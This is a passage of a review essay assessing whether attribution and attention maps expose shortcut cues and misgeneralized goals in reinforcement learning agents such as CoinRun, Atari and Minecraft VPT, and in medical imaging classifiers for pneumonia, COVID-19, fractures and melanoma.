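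The main theorem is about worst cases. Every rule fails on some model in the class, but training might rarely produce such a model. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

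The image result is less damaging than it sounds because each feature was a single pixel. Auditors normally look at whole regions, and a method might be more informative about a coin than about one of its pixels.

Some cases escape the theorem. All the usual methods give correct answers for linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Occlusion is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, although V = max(c, w) shows that its maps can still mislead. The most dependable alternative is to vary the feature and run the model repeatedly. With n random queries, specificity is perfect and

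sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest response worth detecting and L is the steepest slope the model can have. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 90%. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% could take roughly 20,000 queries.

### Scenes in which the cues come apart

An auditor can compare maps of more than one frame. In a frame with the coin but no wall, integrated gradients gives the coin 1 under V = c + w and 0 under V = 2cw. V = max(c, w) also gives the coin 1 in that frame, but its total with both cues present is 1 instead of 2. Four scenes, showing neither cue, only the coin, only the wall, and both, are enough to distinguish any two functions of c and w. Using the coin-only frame as the baseline for a map of the full scene also separates V = c + w from V = 2cw,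 because that baseline shows the coin without the wall.

This is a good reply to the coin-and-wall examples, but it makes the map less important. If the frame and the baseline differ only in the coin, then by completeness the coin's score must equal the change in output. The auditor could get the same number by running the network on both images and subtracting one output from the other.

Maps can save much more work when nobody knows which cues to vary. Testing every combination of twenty cues, each present or absent, takes 2²⁰ scenes, which is more than a million. If maps narrow the list to two cues, four scenes are enough. But a list drawn from occlusion maps may omit a pair of interchangeable cues, as in V = max(c, w).

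Suspecting the right pair is hard even after the failure, as the need for a permeable wall in CoinRun showed. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behavior. Everything an agent has done can be optimal under two different rewards, even if the best action in a new situation depends on which reward is used.

An auditor who doesn't already suspect a particular wrong goal needs a wide range of scenes, some of which may already be in the training data. In CoinRun, the coin stands just in front of the end wall, so it might scroll into view slightly before the wall does. A frame from that moment would show the coin without the wall, but the two cues would still predict the same thing, because a coin at the edge of the screen means that the level is nearly over.

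A larger separation between the cheese and the corner would be more useful. Langosco and colleagues also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, and the mice kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Their training mazes would have included frames in which the cheese and the corner lay in different directions. A policy map of such a frame could help show whether the mouse was following the cheese or the corner, although the mouse's next move might show that too.

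Comparing maps from several retrained agents gives information about the training levels rather than about any one agent's goal. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stay stable under retraining and rank every feature. For two interchangeable features, retraining with a new random seed reverses the order half the time. Averaging over 25 or more models gives a stable result, but the two features come out tied. A developer who saw a tie between the coin and the wall would have a useful warning that the training levels do not determine which one an agent learns to value, but would still not know which one the agent about to be deployed has learned to value.

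## Do saliency and attention readings of other agents survive a test?

In CoinRun, moving the coin showed that a plausible reading of an agent's attribution maps was wrong. Researchers have seldom tested their readings of other agents this way. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used attribution maps as evidence. All 46 claims relied on a highlighted region as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behavior. Only three came with a further experiment.

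Tests supported those three readings. Maps suggested that one agent had memorized positions in Ms. Pac-Man, so the researchers placed an extra pellet beside a familiar route, and the agent left it uneaten. A Space Invaders agent seemed to shoot habitually from the left edge. When the researchers turned the enemy ships' triangular formation upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the submarine game Seaquest, visualizations suggested that an agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low, and further runs showed that it died mostly of suffocation. All three faults look more like memorized habits or missing skills than wrong goals. Researchers may also be more likely to publish tests that confirm their readings.

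The other 43 claims are untested and may still be true. Some would be hard to test. Atrey and colleagues give the example of a claim that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy. It is unclear what observation would count against that.

### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Occlusion and blur maps alter pixels, which produces frames that the game would not draw. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's state, such as the positions of bricks and enemies, and let the game draw a normal frame from it. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters control this state.

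They also wrote each reading as a prediction with three parts: what the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what it does as a result. If an agent has learned to recognize an object, its maps should highlight that object in much the same way after a change that preserves the object's meaning in the game, such as mirroring. They tested three predictions with gradient maps, blur maps and maps that cover whole objects.

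The first prediction concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it and scores quickly. Maps highlight the tunnel, and a popular reading is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick wall, first alone and then together with the ball and paddle. Both changes altered the pattern and intensity of the highlighting around the tunnel. When they slid the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened to the left and strengthened to the right. The highlighting therefore depended heavily on where the tunnel was.

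This counts against the idea that the agent recognizes tunnels wherever they are. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent aims at tunnels where it usually digs them, because it measured changes in the maps, not where the agent sent the ball. It also doesn't refute the readings of other Breakout agents, which had different networks and training. But the original map could not show whether the agent was aiming at the gap or at that part of the wall, which is the same ambiguity as between the cheese and the corner.

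The second prediction came from Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player covers a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent was using the score as a guide to where it was on a memorized route. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
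- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They froze it for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes reduced the agent's reward, usually because it died early, and some reduced it much more than others. Yet the highlighting on the score changed over time in almost the same way as in ordinary play. The correlation between the change in highlighting and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 for the maps that cover objects, from 0.26 to 0.29 for gradient maps, and from −0.10 to −0.02 for blur maps. Even the highest correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

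This result is more encouraging for an auditor than it looks. The number on the screen has no effect on the enemies or the passages, so a sound agent has little reason to depend on it. This agent did depend on it, and the maps correctly highlighted it as a suspicious cue, although an auditor could not have used them to predict how the agent would behave once the cue changed.

The third prediction was that enemies attract more highlighting as they get closer, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, blur maps gave this some support, with correlations between distance and highlighting of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations fell to between −0.13 and 0.13, so someone watching the maps could easily have inferred a relationship that wasn't there. Maps made by covering objects showed no consistent relationship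 in ordinary play and almost none after the enemies were moved.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are useful for exploring hypotheses but cannot by themselves explain an agent's behavior. Three predictions in two games are too few to show how often readings of these maps fail, but they do show that a reading can seem obvious over many frames and still fail when someone changes the game.

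### A planted cue that maps revealed

The best evidence for maps comes from an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues knew what the agents relied on. They displayed a strong expert agent's preferred action as a row of "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, then trained new agents to copy the expert's choices. An agent could do this by reading the hints and ignoring the game. They trained control agents in the same way but gave the hint pixels random values, so these agents had to learn from the game itself.

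After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell the control agents from the others by watching them play. Blur maps showed a clear difference in all three games they tried. Because the control agents' frames also contained hint pixels, the maps distinguished agents that used these pixels from agents that only saw them.

Greydanus and colleagues then asked 31 university students to compare a hint-reading Breakout agent with a control agent. The students watched videos of both and answered questions, including which agent had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with the maps added.

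| Answer | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Hint-reading agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. The students also had to name the information each agent mainly used. Without maps, 21 said the hint-reading agent used the ball, while with maps, 21 said it used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball, because the maps highlighted both in some frames.

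Every student saw the plain videos first, so a second look may explain part of the gain. Even with maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the sound agent. All the students also had a sound agent for comparison, which an auditor usually lacks.

The cue was about as easy to spot as possible. It was in a fixed place outside the area of play, and a sound agent had no reason to use it, though even a sound CoinRun agent has reason to watch the wall. The agents that used the hint had also learned a shortcut for imitating an expert rather than a goal from reward. The experiment shows that maps can reveal a visible cue that isn't apparent from behavior, and that people without training in the field can often recognize it.

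Maps also helped Greydanus and colleagues understand why some agents played badly. Several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents appeared to follow the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the game's rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost carried no penalty, which was a useful discovery about a capability failure.

Zuo and colleagues showed 63 participants nine decisions by game-playing agents with maps from VisionMask, and over 89% said that the maps helped them understand the decisions. This measures whether viewers found the maps helpful. Greydanus and colleagues asked a question with a correct answer, so their study could also show when a viewer was wrong.

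Zuo and colleagues tested some individual readings by removing what the maps highlighted. In Super Mario Bros., the agent was moving Mario left, apparently to avoid a Piranha Plant, but chose to jump right once the plant was removed. In Seaquest, removing a shark made the agent stop firing. These examples support the maps as explanations of single decisions, but they don't show which goal the agent learned. It would dodge the plant for the same reason whether it had learned to finish the level or just to keep moving right.

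### The opponent's paddle in Pong

Pong is a harder case because an unwanted cue, the opponent's paddle, is one of the main objects in the game. The agent moves its own paddle up and down to return a ball past the opponent. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, noticed that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a slight delay. Over 100,000 frames, the two heights had a correlation of 99.6%. An agent can therefore put its paddle in the right place by watching the opponent instead of the ball.

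The suspicion came from a type of agent whose decisions people can read directly. It lists the objects in the frame and their positions, computes relations between them, such as vertical distance, and feeds these relations to a decision tree that chooses a move. In one frame, the branch that led to the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball. The researchers suggest that the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

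Delfosse and colleagues then hid the opponent while letting it play as before. Both the readable agents and ordinary deep networks dropped to about the level of random play. On normal Pong, the deep networks had won by an average of 16 points out of a possible 21.

Maps of the deep networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles. They included the unwanted cue, the opponent's paddle, but didn't show that it was unwanted. A sound agent would also watch the opponent in order to hit the ball past it. Delfosse and colleagues say that their result calls the faithfulness of such maps into question, but the maps could have been accurate. An agent might use the ball's horizontal position for timing and the opponent's paddle for height, and an accurate map of that agent would highlight all three objects.

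Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test, because a Pong screen with one paddle is unlike anything in training and might confuse an agent for that reason alone. A second version of the game avoids this by keeping the opponent visible but making it stand still after it returns the ball. The readable agents, when retrained without any information about the opponent, played well whether or not it was visible, so the game does not require an agent to see the opponent.

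Delfosse and colleagues call the fault goal misalignment, but a low score could come from either a wrong goal or a capability failure. An auditor would have to look at the paddle's movements to tell which it was. The agent would be competently pursuing a proxy if it lined up its paddle with the motionless opponent while the ball went past, but it would have lost the ability to play if its paddle just drifted.

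Several years earlier, blur maps had led Greydanus and colleagues to suspect that a Pong agent was overfitted to its opponent. The agent won over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While it lined up this shot, the maps highlighted its own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. The researchers inferred that the agent was carrying out a fixed sequence of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

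They did not test the inference, and the map has another possible explanation. The agent had a memory, and the method blurred only the latest frame, so the agent could have worked out the ball's position from earlier frames. Blurring the ball would then have made little difference even though the agent was tracking it. The later result on hidden opponents makes overfitting to the opponent more plausible in general, but it came from different agents, whose maps did highlight the ball.

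*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of intervention test to many Atari games, changing them in ways that should make them no harder for a person. For example, one change to Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopped all the cars. About 130 people each practiced one of 15 games and then played both the original and a changed version. They scored higher on the changed version in 13 of the games and lower in two.

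Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Agents that used decision trees over lists of objects held up better, losing less than 30% on nine games.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents rely on shortcuts. The agents' scores show that they depend on something that changed in the games, but an agent that freezes in an unfamiliar scene would also score badly without pursuing a wrong goal. The paper argues that the Pong maps mislead viewers into thinking the agent attends to everything relevant, and it uses changed games to find faults.

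### A villager under the leaves

The Minecraft agent VPT has 250 million parameters, many more than the Atari agents. Its developers trained it on 70,000 hours of video of people playing and then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make a diamond pickaxe. It begins almost every game by walking to the nearest tree and chopping it for wood.

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found that VPT would also attack a villager standing under leaves. They got the idea from knowing that vision models often recognize objects by spurious cues, not from an attribution map, and wondered whether VPT would mistake something else under leaves for a trunk. In ordinary villages, VPT sometimes attacked villagers but stopped when they ran away. So they built a scene in which invisible blocks held a villager in brown clothes where a tree trunk would be, with leaves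 and logs overhead. Killing the villager takes about 20 punches, and VPT did so in roughly 30% of episodes.

Jucys and colleagues made gradient and SmoothGrad maps as an additional check on their existing hypotheses. From a distance, the maps highlighted a tree's leaves more than its trunk. When a real tree and the villager were both in view, the real tree was highlighted slightly more. The emphasis on leaves fits the agent's mistake, and an auditor who saw it before knowing about the mistake might have thought to test the agent with something else under the leaves. But it would not have been a warning sign, because leaves are a sensible way to find a tree from far away.

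The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. One could also say that the agent still had the goal of getting wood but failed to recognize what it was hitting. In one episode it attacked the villager and then opened its inventory, as it normally does after chopping a tree. The inventory was empty, but opening it fits an agent that expected logs. Attribution would have trouble separating the two descriptions, since both predict highlighting on the villager and the leaves.

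The case also shows how long an intervention test can take. VPT samples its actions from a probability distribution, so the same scene can lead to different behavior. With two villagers at equal distances, it went to each about half the time, and once it turned around and walked away. Jucys and colleagues once saw it throw away the logs they had given it and go looking for trees, and they needed more than 500 further episodes to see this again. At about 15 minutes of processor time per episode, estimating a rate of 30% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 320 episodes, or 80 hours. A map that directed an auditor to the right scene could save a good deal of that time.

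### Agents with built-in attention

Some agents compute attention weights over the image as part of choosing an action. In 2019, Mott and colleagues built an Atari agent with several attention heads, each with its own map. They described some patterns in these maps as trip-wires. In Space Invaders, for example, two spots of attention stayed on either side of the player's ship, and when a bullet crossed one, the agent moved the other way.

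Atrey and colleagues' survey includes nine claims based on attention maps, none of which came with a further experiment. The trip-wire claim would be easy to test by placing bullets just inside and just outside the trip-wire spots and comparing the agent's moves. Another two claims concern Breakout agents built by Nikulin and colleagues. One agent's attention moved to the end of a tunnel as soon as it was complete, which they took as a sign that the agent saw the tunnel as a good place to shoot. A second agent's attention settled on the upper part of the screen after it had destroyed several bricks there. They speculated that this agent had no concept of a tunnel and aimed where it had succeeded before. That could also explain the first agent's behavior, and moving the tunnel would help to decide between the two explanations.

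An attention map can also highlight the wrong place. Pham and Cangelosi, in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, trace this to how convolutional layers divide an image. Suppose a frame is 84 pixels wide and the layer divides it into 8-pixel windows that start every 4 pixels. This gives 20 overlapping windows, so the attention map has 20 columns. To display the map, software stretches each column to 84/20 = 4.2 pixels. The first window covers the first 8 pixels of the frame, but its column covers only the first 4.2 pixels of the display. An object at the right edge of that window therefore appears up to 3.8 pixels too far left. The ball in Pong is only a pixel or two wide at this resolution, so the highlight could miss it completely.

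Pham and Cangelosi point out that in published Space Invaders maps from Mott and colleagues' agent, one attention head's highlights lie to the upper left of enemies and another's to the lower left. Their own design removes this shift by computing attention from non-overlapping windows, then passes the result to ordinary convolutional layers. Across 57 Atari games, its maps line up with objects more closely, and it scores comparably to a conventional network. Pham and Cangelosi judged the maps by eye and did not test whether any agent had a wrong goal.

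Pham and Cangelosi took an agent trained on the game Krull and ran it on a different game, Hero, then did the reverse. The attention maps still highlighted objects. They interpret this as transferred knowledge and as evidence that the maps remain reliable in unfamiliar scenes. But an agent that has never played Hero cannot have learned which objects in Hero matter for reward. The maps may partly highlight whatever stands out, in which case they would look sensible to an auditor even for agents with quite different goals.

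VPT also has built-in attention, but its weights cover the last 128 frames instead of regions of one image, so they could not have been used to pick out the villager. Jucys and colleagues tested one reading of these weights by showing the agent the same frame 1,000 times. One head had attended mostly to every fourth frame, and it still did when the frame never changed, so the pattern could not have been a response to events in the game.

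They also set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, while replaying an episode in which VPT attacked the villager. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was undecided, not when the probability was close to 0% or 100%. Several outputs may carry the same information, and testing them one at a time would then miss their importance, just as covering one of two interchangeable cues does.

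### New maps of CoinRun agents

Pandev (2025) also used CoinRun in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, but did not repeat the test that had exposed the earlier agent. Pandev trained five agents on 10 levels each and made Grad-CAM maps at five points in training. Some of the agents earned an extra curiosity reward for reaching situations that were new to them or that they could not yet predict well.

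Judged by eye, the maps of one agent trained with a curiosity reward became increasingly focused on platform edges and collectible items, while those of an agent without that reward stayed diffuse. Pandev interprets the focused maps as a sign of more structured attention. The study reports no interventions to test these readings and no tests on levels where the coin was moved.

Its own results give a reason for caution about focused maps, because the agent that had them earned less reward from the game than two others, one of which had no curiosity reward. An agent could also memorize ten levels, as one agent in the 2020 study seems to have done with 100. The item to collect in CoinRun is the coin, which the 2020 agent's maps also highlighted.

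## Have attribution maps uncovered shortcuts in medical imaging models?

Some of the best-documented shortcuts in networks trained on real data are in models that read medical images. A network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays can learn to recognize the hospital that took the image, much as the mouse learned to go to the corner, and still score well on new images from the same hospitals. Attribution maps have helped researchers identify what several of these networks relied on. In most of the audits, though, someone suspected the model before making a map, and the strongest evidence came from changing the images or the test set.

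### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They measured the networks' performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

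They worried that nobody had tested whether such networks worked at hospitals other than those that supplied the training images. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of the NIH's. As a result, about 91% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the pneumonia-free images came from the NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image has an AUC of about 0.86, the average of those two shares.

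A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone, 0.733 on the NIH's alone, and 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana. Much of its success on the combined images seems to have come from telling the hospitals apart.

To test this, Zech and colleagues put together five groups of 20,000 patients. They kept the overall prevalence of pneumonia at 5% in each group but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

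| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. They did worse on images from Indiana, but those results are imprecise because the images included only 39 cases of pneumonia. This comparison is good evidence that the networks used a shortcut, and it did not require an attribution map.

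Zech and colleagues made the maps from a separate network, which they trained to identify the hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH images. Its maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. This explained how a network could recognize a hospital, but it didn't show that the pneumonia network used the token.

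Other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. The maps divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Some of these cells may have been picking up the token from a distance, because cells this deep in a network take in information from a wide area. The researchers had to subtract the average from each map to make the token stand out. Someone who saw only the finished heatmap might have wrongly concluded that covering the tokens would solve the problem.

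Zech and colleagues found another clue by looking at the images directly. A network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy on portable X-rays, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colors, so air looked white. Inversion affects every pixel, so it isn't obvious how a heatmap could show it.

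### The COVID-19 audit

In 2020, many researchers reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) were suspicious of these results because most of the projects had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources so predicted the disease perfectly, which they call near worst-case confounding.

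DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt this situation and then a seemingly better one:

- Dataset I combined 408 COVID-19 images, mostly cropped from the figures of scientific papers and collected from websites, with 112,120 images without COVID-19 from the NIH.
- Dataset II took both kinds from the region of Valencia in Spain. Its 1,596 COVID-19 images came from several hospitals, and its 96,270 other images came from one hospital at an earlier time.

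Researchers trained the same type of network that several published projects had used. They made hundreds of variants because following the published instructions can produce many different networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

The networks trained on Dataset I did very well on new images from Dataset I but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. If "half" refers to the advantage over guessing, an AUC of 1 would fall to 0.75. Performance also dropped when networks trained on Dataset II were tested on Dataset I, which surprised the researchers, who had expected images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, likewise found that networks had high accuracy on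 sources seen in training and poor accuracy on others.

A fall in performance doesn't by itself prove a shortcut. The networks might have been too complex, but simpler ones had the same problem. The label might also have meant different things across datasets, since images in scientific papers probably show clearer signs of disease than those of everyone who tests positive. But when DeGrave and colleagues relabeled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the gap in performance remained.

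#### What the maps marked

They made their maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines instead of relying on one. The baselines were training images without COVID-19, so a map showed what made an image's score differ from the score of a typical negative image.

Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the left and right markers, whose style differed between the two sources, and arrows that appeared only in images taken from publications. In one image of a COVID-19 patient, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. In another, the only highlighted area was the diaphragm, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19.

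The paper says that methods of this type provably give importance to the pixels that matter and none to those that don't. The first claim is too strong, because when cues interact, integrated gradients can give a cue a score of zero even though the output depends on it, as with the coin in V = c + 3w − 2cw. The maps were a good way to find possible shortcuts, but DeGrave and colleagues were right to test what they found.

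#### Translating and editing the images

They first trained a pair of image-translation networks on each dataset. One learned to make an image without COVID-19 look as if it came from the COVID-19 source, and the other learned the reverse. Two more networks were trained to tell translated images from real ones, which pushed the translation networks to change whatever distinguished the sources. The translation networks also had to recover the original image when they translated it and then translated it back, which discouraged needless changes.

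The translators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed left–right markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers usually assigned the translated images to the opposite class, so the changes must have included most of what the classifiers relied on. But the translators changed the lungs and the markers together, so this test can't show how much each mattered.

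To separate the cues, DeGrave and colleagues edited images by hand. They swapped the left–right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size:

| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marker from the negative image put into the positive one | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
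| Marker from the positive image put into the negative one | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A rise of 13.85 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about a million, and a fall of 5.63 divides them by about 280. A small marker could therefore outweigh everything else in the image. These figures come from individual images, so they don't measure how often the marker decides the diagnosis.

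The shoulder edit is this audit's best example of a map leading to a discovery, because few people would have thought of testing shoulders without the maps. The maps highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in COVID-19 images but not in the others. The researchers noticed that shoulders tended to sit at the top edge of the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the rest, and guessed that the networks were relying on the top corners. When they moved a patient's shoulders into the top corners, the COVID-19 score rose and the maps began to highlight the shoulders.

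Uncovering the shortcuts also took many maps. One of the researchers told the Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, that a model can appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that problems become clear only over many images.

#### Why a second hospital may not reveal a shortcut

DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing on external data (images from other hospitals), the usual safeguard against shortcuts, isn't enough because some shortcuts work everywhere. They trained networks to recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks also worked on images from new hospitals. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both the training and external data, a network could use sex to improve its score on both. The difference in how patients were positioned also existed in both datasets.

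The direction of the X-ray beam is a realistic example. Staff usually aim the beam at the patient's back, but they reverse it for patients too ill to get into position. A network that learned to associate the reversed view with COVID-19 might do fairly well at any hospital, but it would be detecting how ill the patient seemed to the staff.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because half of it disappeared at new hospitals and shortcuts explain part of what was left. They didn't measure how much of the remainder came from shortcuts, so "minority" is an estimate. The general point is sound, and it means attribution can do something external testing can't. A map can highlight a left–right marker on a training image before anyone has collected data from another hospital. It helped that the marker was a visible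 object that no sound model would need.

### A scanner and a surgical pen

In the next two cases, researchers found the shortcut mainly through a well-designed test set. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) followed up the pneumonia study with 23,602 hip X-rays, 3% of which showed a fracture. Grouping the images by their features showed that they varied most by scanner. A network identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 but detected fractures with an AUC of only 0.78. Hospital records alone, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

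To find out what the fracture model relied on, Badgeley and colleagues chose test images without fractures that increasingly resembled the fracture cases in other respects.

| How the test images were matched | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Not matched | 0.77 |
| By age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also by body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also by hospital variables, including the scanner | 0.52 |

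When patient and hospital details could no longer help the model, it did no better than chance. Matching patients only by age and sex, as a careful developer might well have done, would not have revealed the problem.

They then ran the same kind of test on another group's hip fracture model, whose AUC stayed at 0.99. That model used a high-resolution crop of the hip joint, while their own model shrank the whole image to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers, which may have discarded the fracture. The second test also had fewer variables to match. Even so, the method flagged one model and cleared another, which few audits based on attribution maps have done.

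Badgeley and colleagues did not report attribution maps for the fracture model. A map might have highlighted scanner-specific markings, but nothing in a hip X-ray shows a recent fall or an urgent order. Matching, however, works only for variables that a hospital has recorded and an auditor thinks to include.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious spot before surgery, so ink may have appeared beside melanomas in the training images. The researchers photographed the same spots with and without violet ink. Of 107 harmless moles, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 without ink and 58 with it. Cropping out the ink reduced the false alarms to 3.

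Gradient maps highlighted the ink, consistent with the experiment. But the researchers had set out to study the ink, and the paired photographs would have shown its effect without the maps. Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) advised keeping ink out of training images.

### Tubes, wires and cropped lungs

A map that highlights both the disease and something suspicious is harder to interpret. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, retrained ten published designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centers. Collecting X-rays with and without COVID-19 from many hospitals should remove the worst of the earlier confounding. The best model had an AUC of 0.78 at an independent hospital trust in Leeds and 0.71 at a hospital in Granada, Spain, while many of the original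 publications reported figures above 0.90.

Harkness and colleagues made attribution maps for images that this model had correctly labeled as COVID-19. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. Finer maps from gradient backpropagation also highlighted written annotations, heart monitor wires and breathing tubes. An auditor using only Grad-CAM might have missed the wires, which are much thinner than one cell of its grid.

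Harkness and colleagues tested the annotations indirectly by training new models on images cropped to the area around the lungs. The best design did slightly worse in Leeds (its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77) and slightly better in Spain. They think the model had lost access to shortcuts outside the lungs. That is plausible, but a change of 0.01 is weak evidence, and it suggests the annotations made little difference to overall performance even if the model used them.

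The tubes and wires remained visible in the cropped images, and maps of the new models still highlighted them. Nobody removed them from an image to see whether the diagnosis changed, so a shortcut is a reasonable suspicion but has not been established. A breathing tube is also informative, because it shows that a patient is seriously ill.

Zech and colleagues describe a similar problem with collapsed lungs. Doctors treat the condition with a chest tube, and many of the NIH images labeled with it show the tube. A network that learned to detect tubes would miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The tube lies in the same part of the chest as the trapped air, so a coarse heatmap might look sensible.

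Researchers can interpret the same highlighted area differently, as they have with the edges of the heart. DeGrave and colleagues took highlighting there as a sign of a shortcut, because the heart's outline changes with the patient's position and the direction of the beam. Harkness and colleagues first listed the area as clinically relevant, but later cited it as evidence that their model may have learned the direction of the beam, which was reversed in 83% of the COVID-19 training images and 65% of the others. The model also produced more false positives on images with the reversed beam, which is stronger evidence than the map that it learned beam direction. However, patients who need the reversed view are also more likely to have other lung problems, which may explain some of the false positives.

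Cropping can even make maps misleadingly reassuring. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, trained networks on whole chest X-rays and on versions with everything but the lungs removed. Grad-CAM and LIME maps suggested that the networks trained on whole X-rays sometimes used features outside the lungs. The networks trained on lungs alone couldn't, but their images still carried a strong bias from their different sources. Maps of these images can highlight only the lungs, so highlighted lungs are weak evidence that the network is detecting disease.

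### Cues without a location

The clearest failure of attribution maps concerns patients' race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from X-rays. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, including at hospitals whose images they had not seen, although radiologists generally believe that they can't tell a patient's race from a medical image. The researchers wanted to know what information the networks were using.

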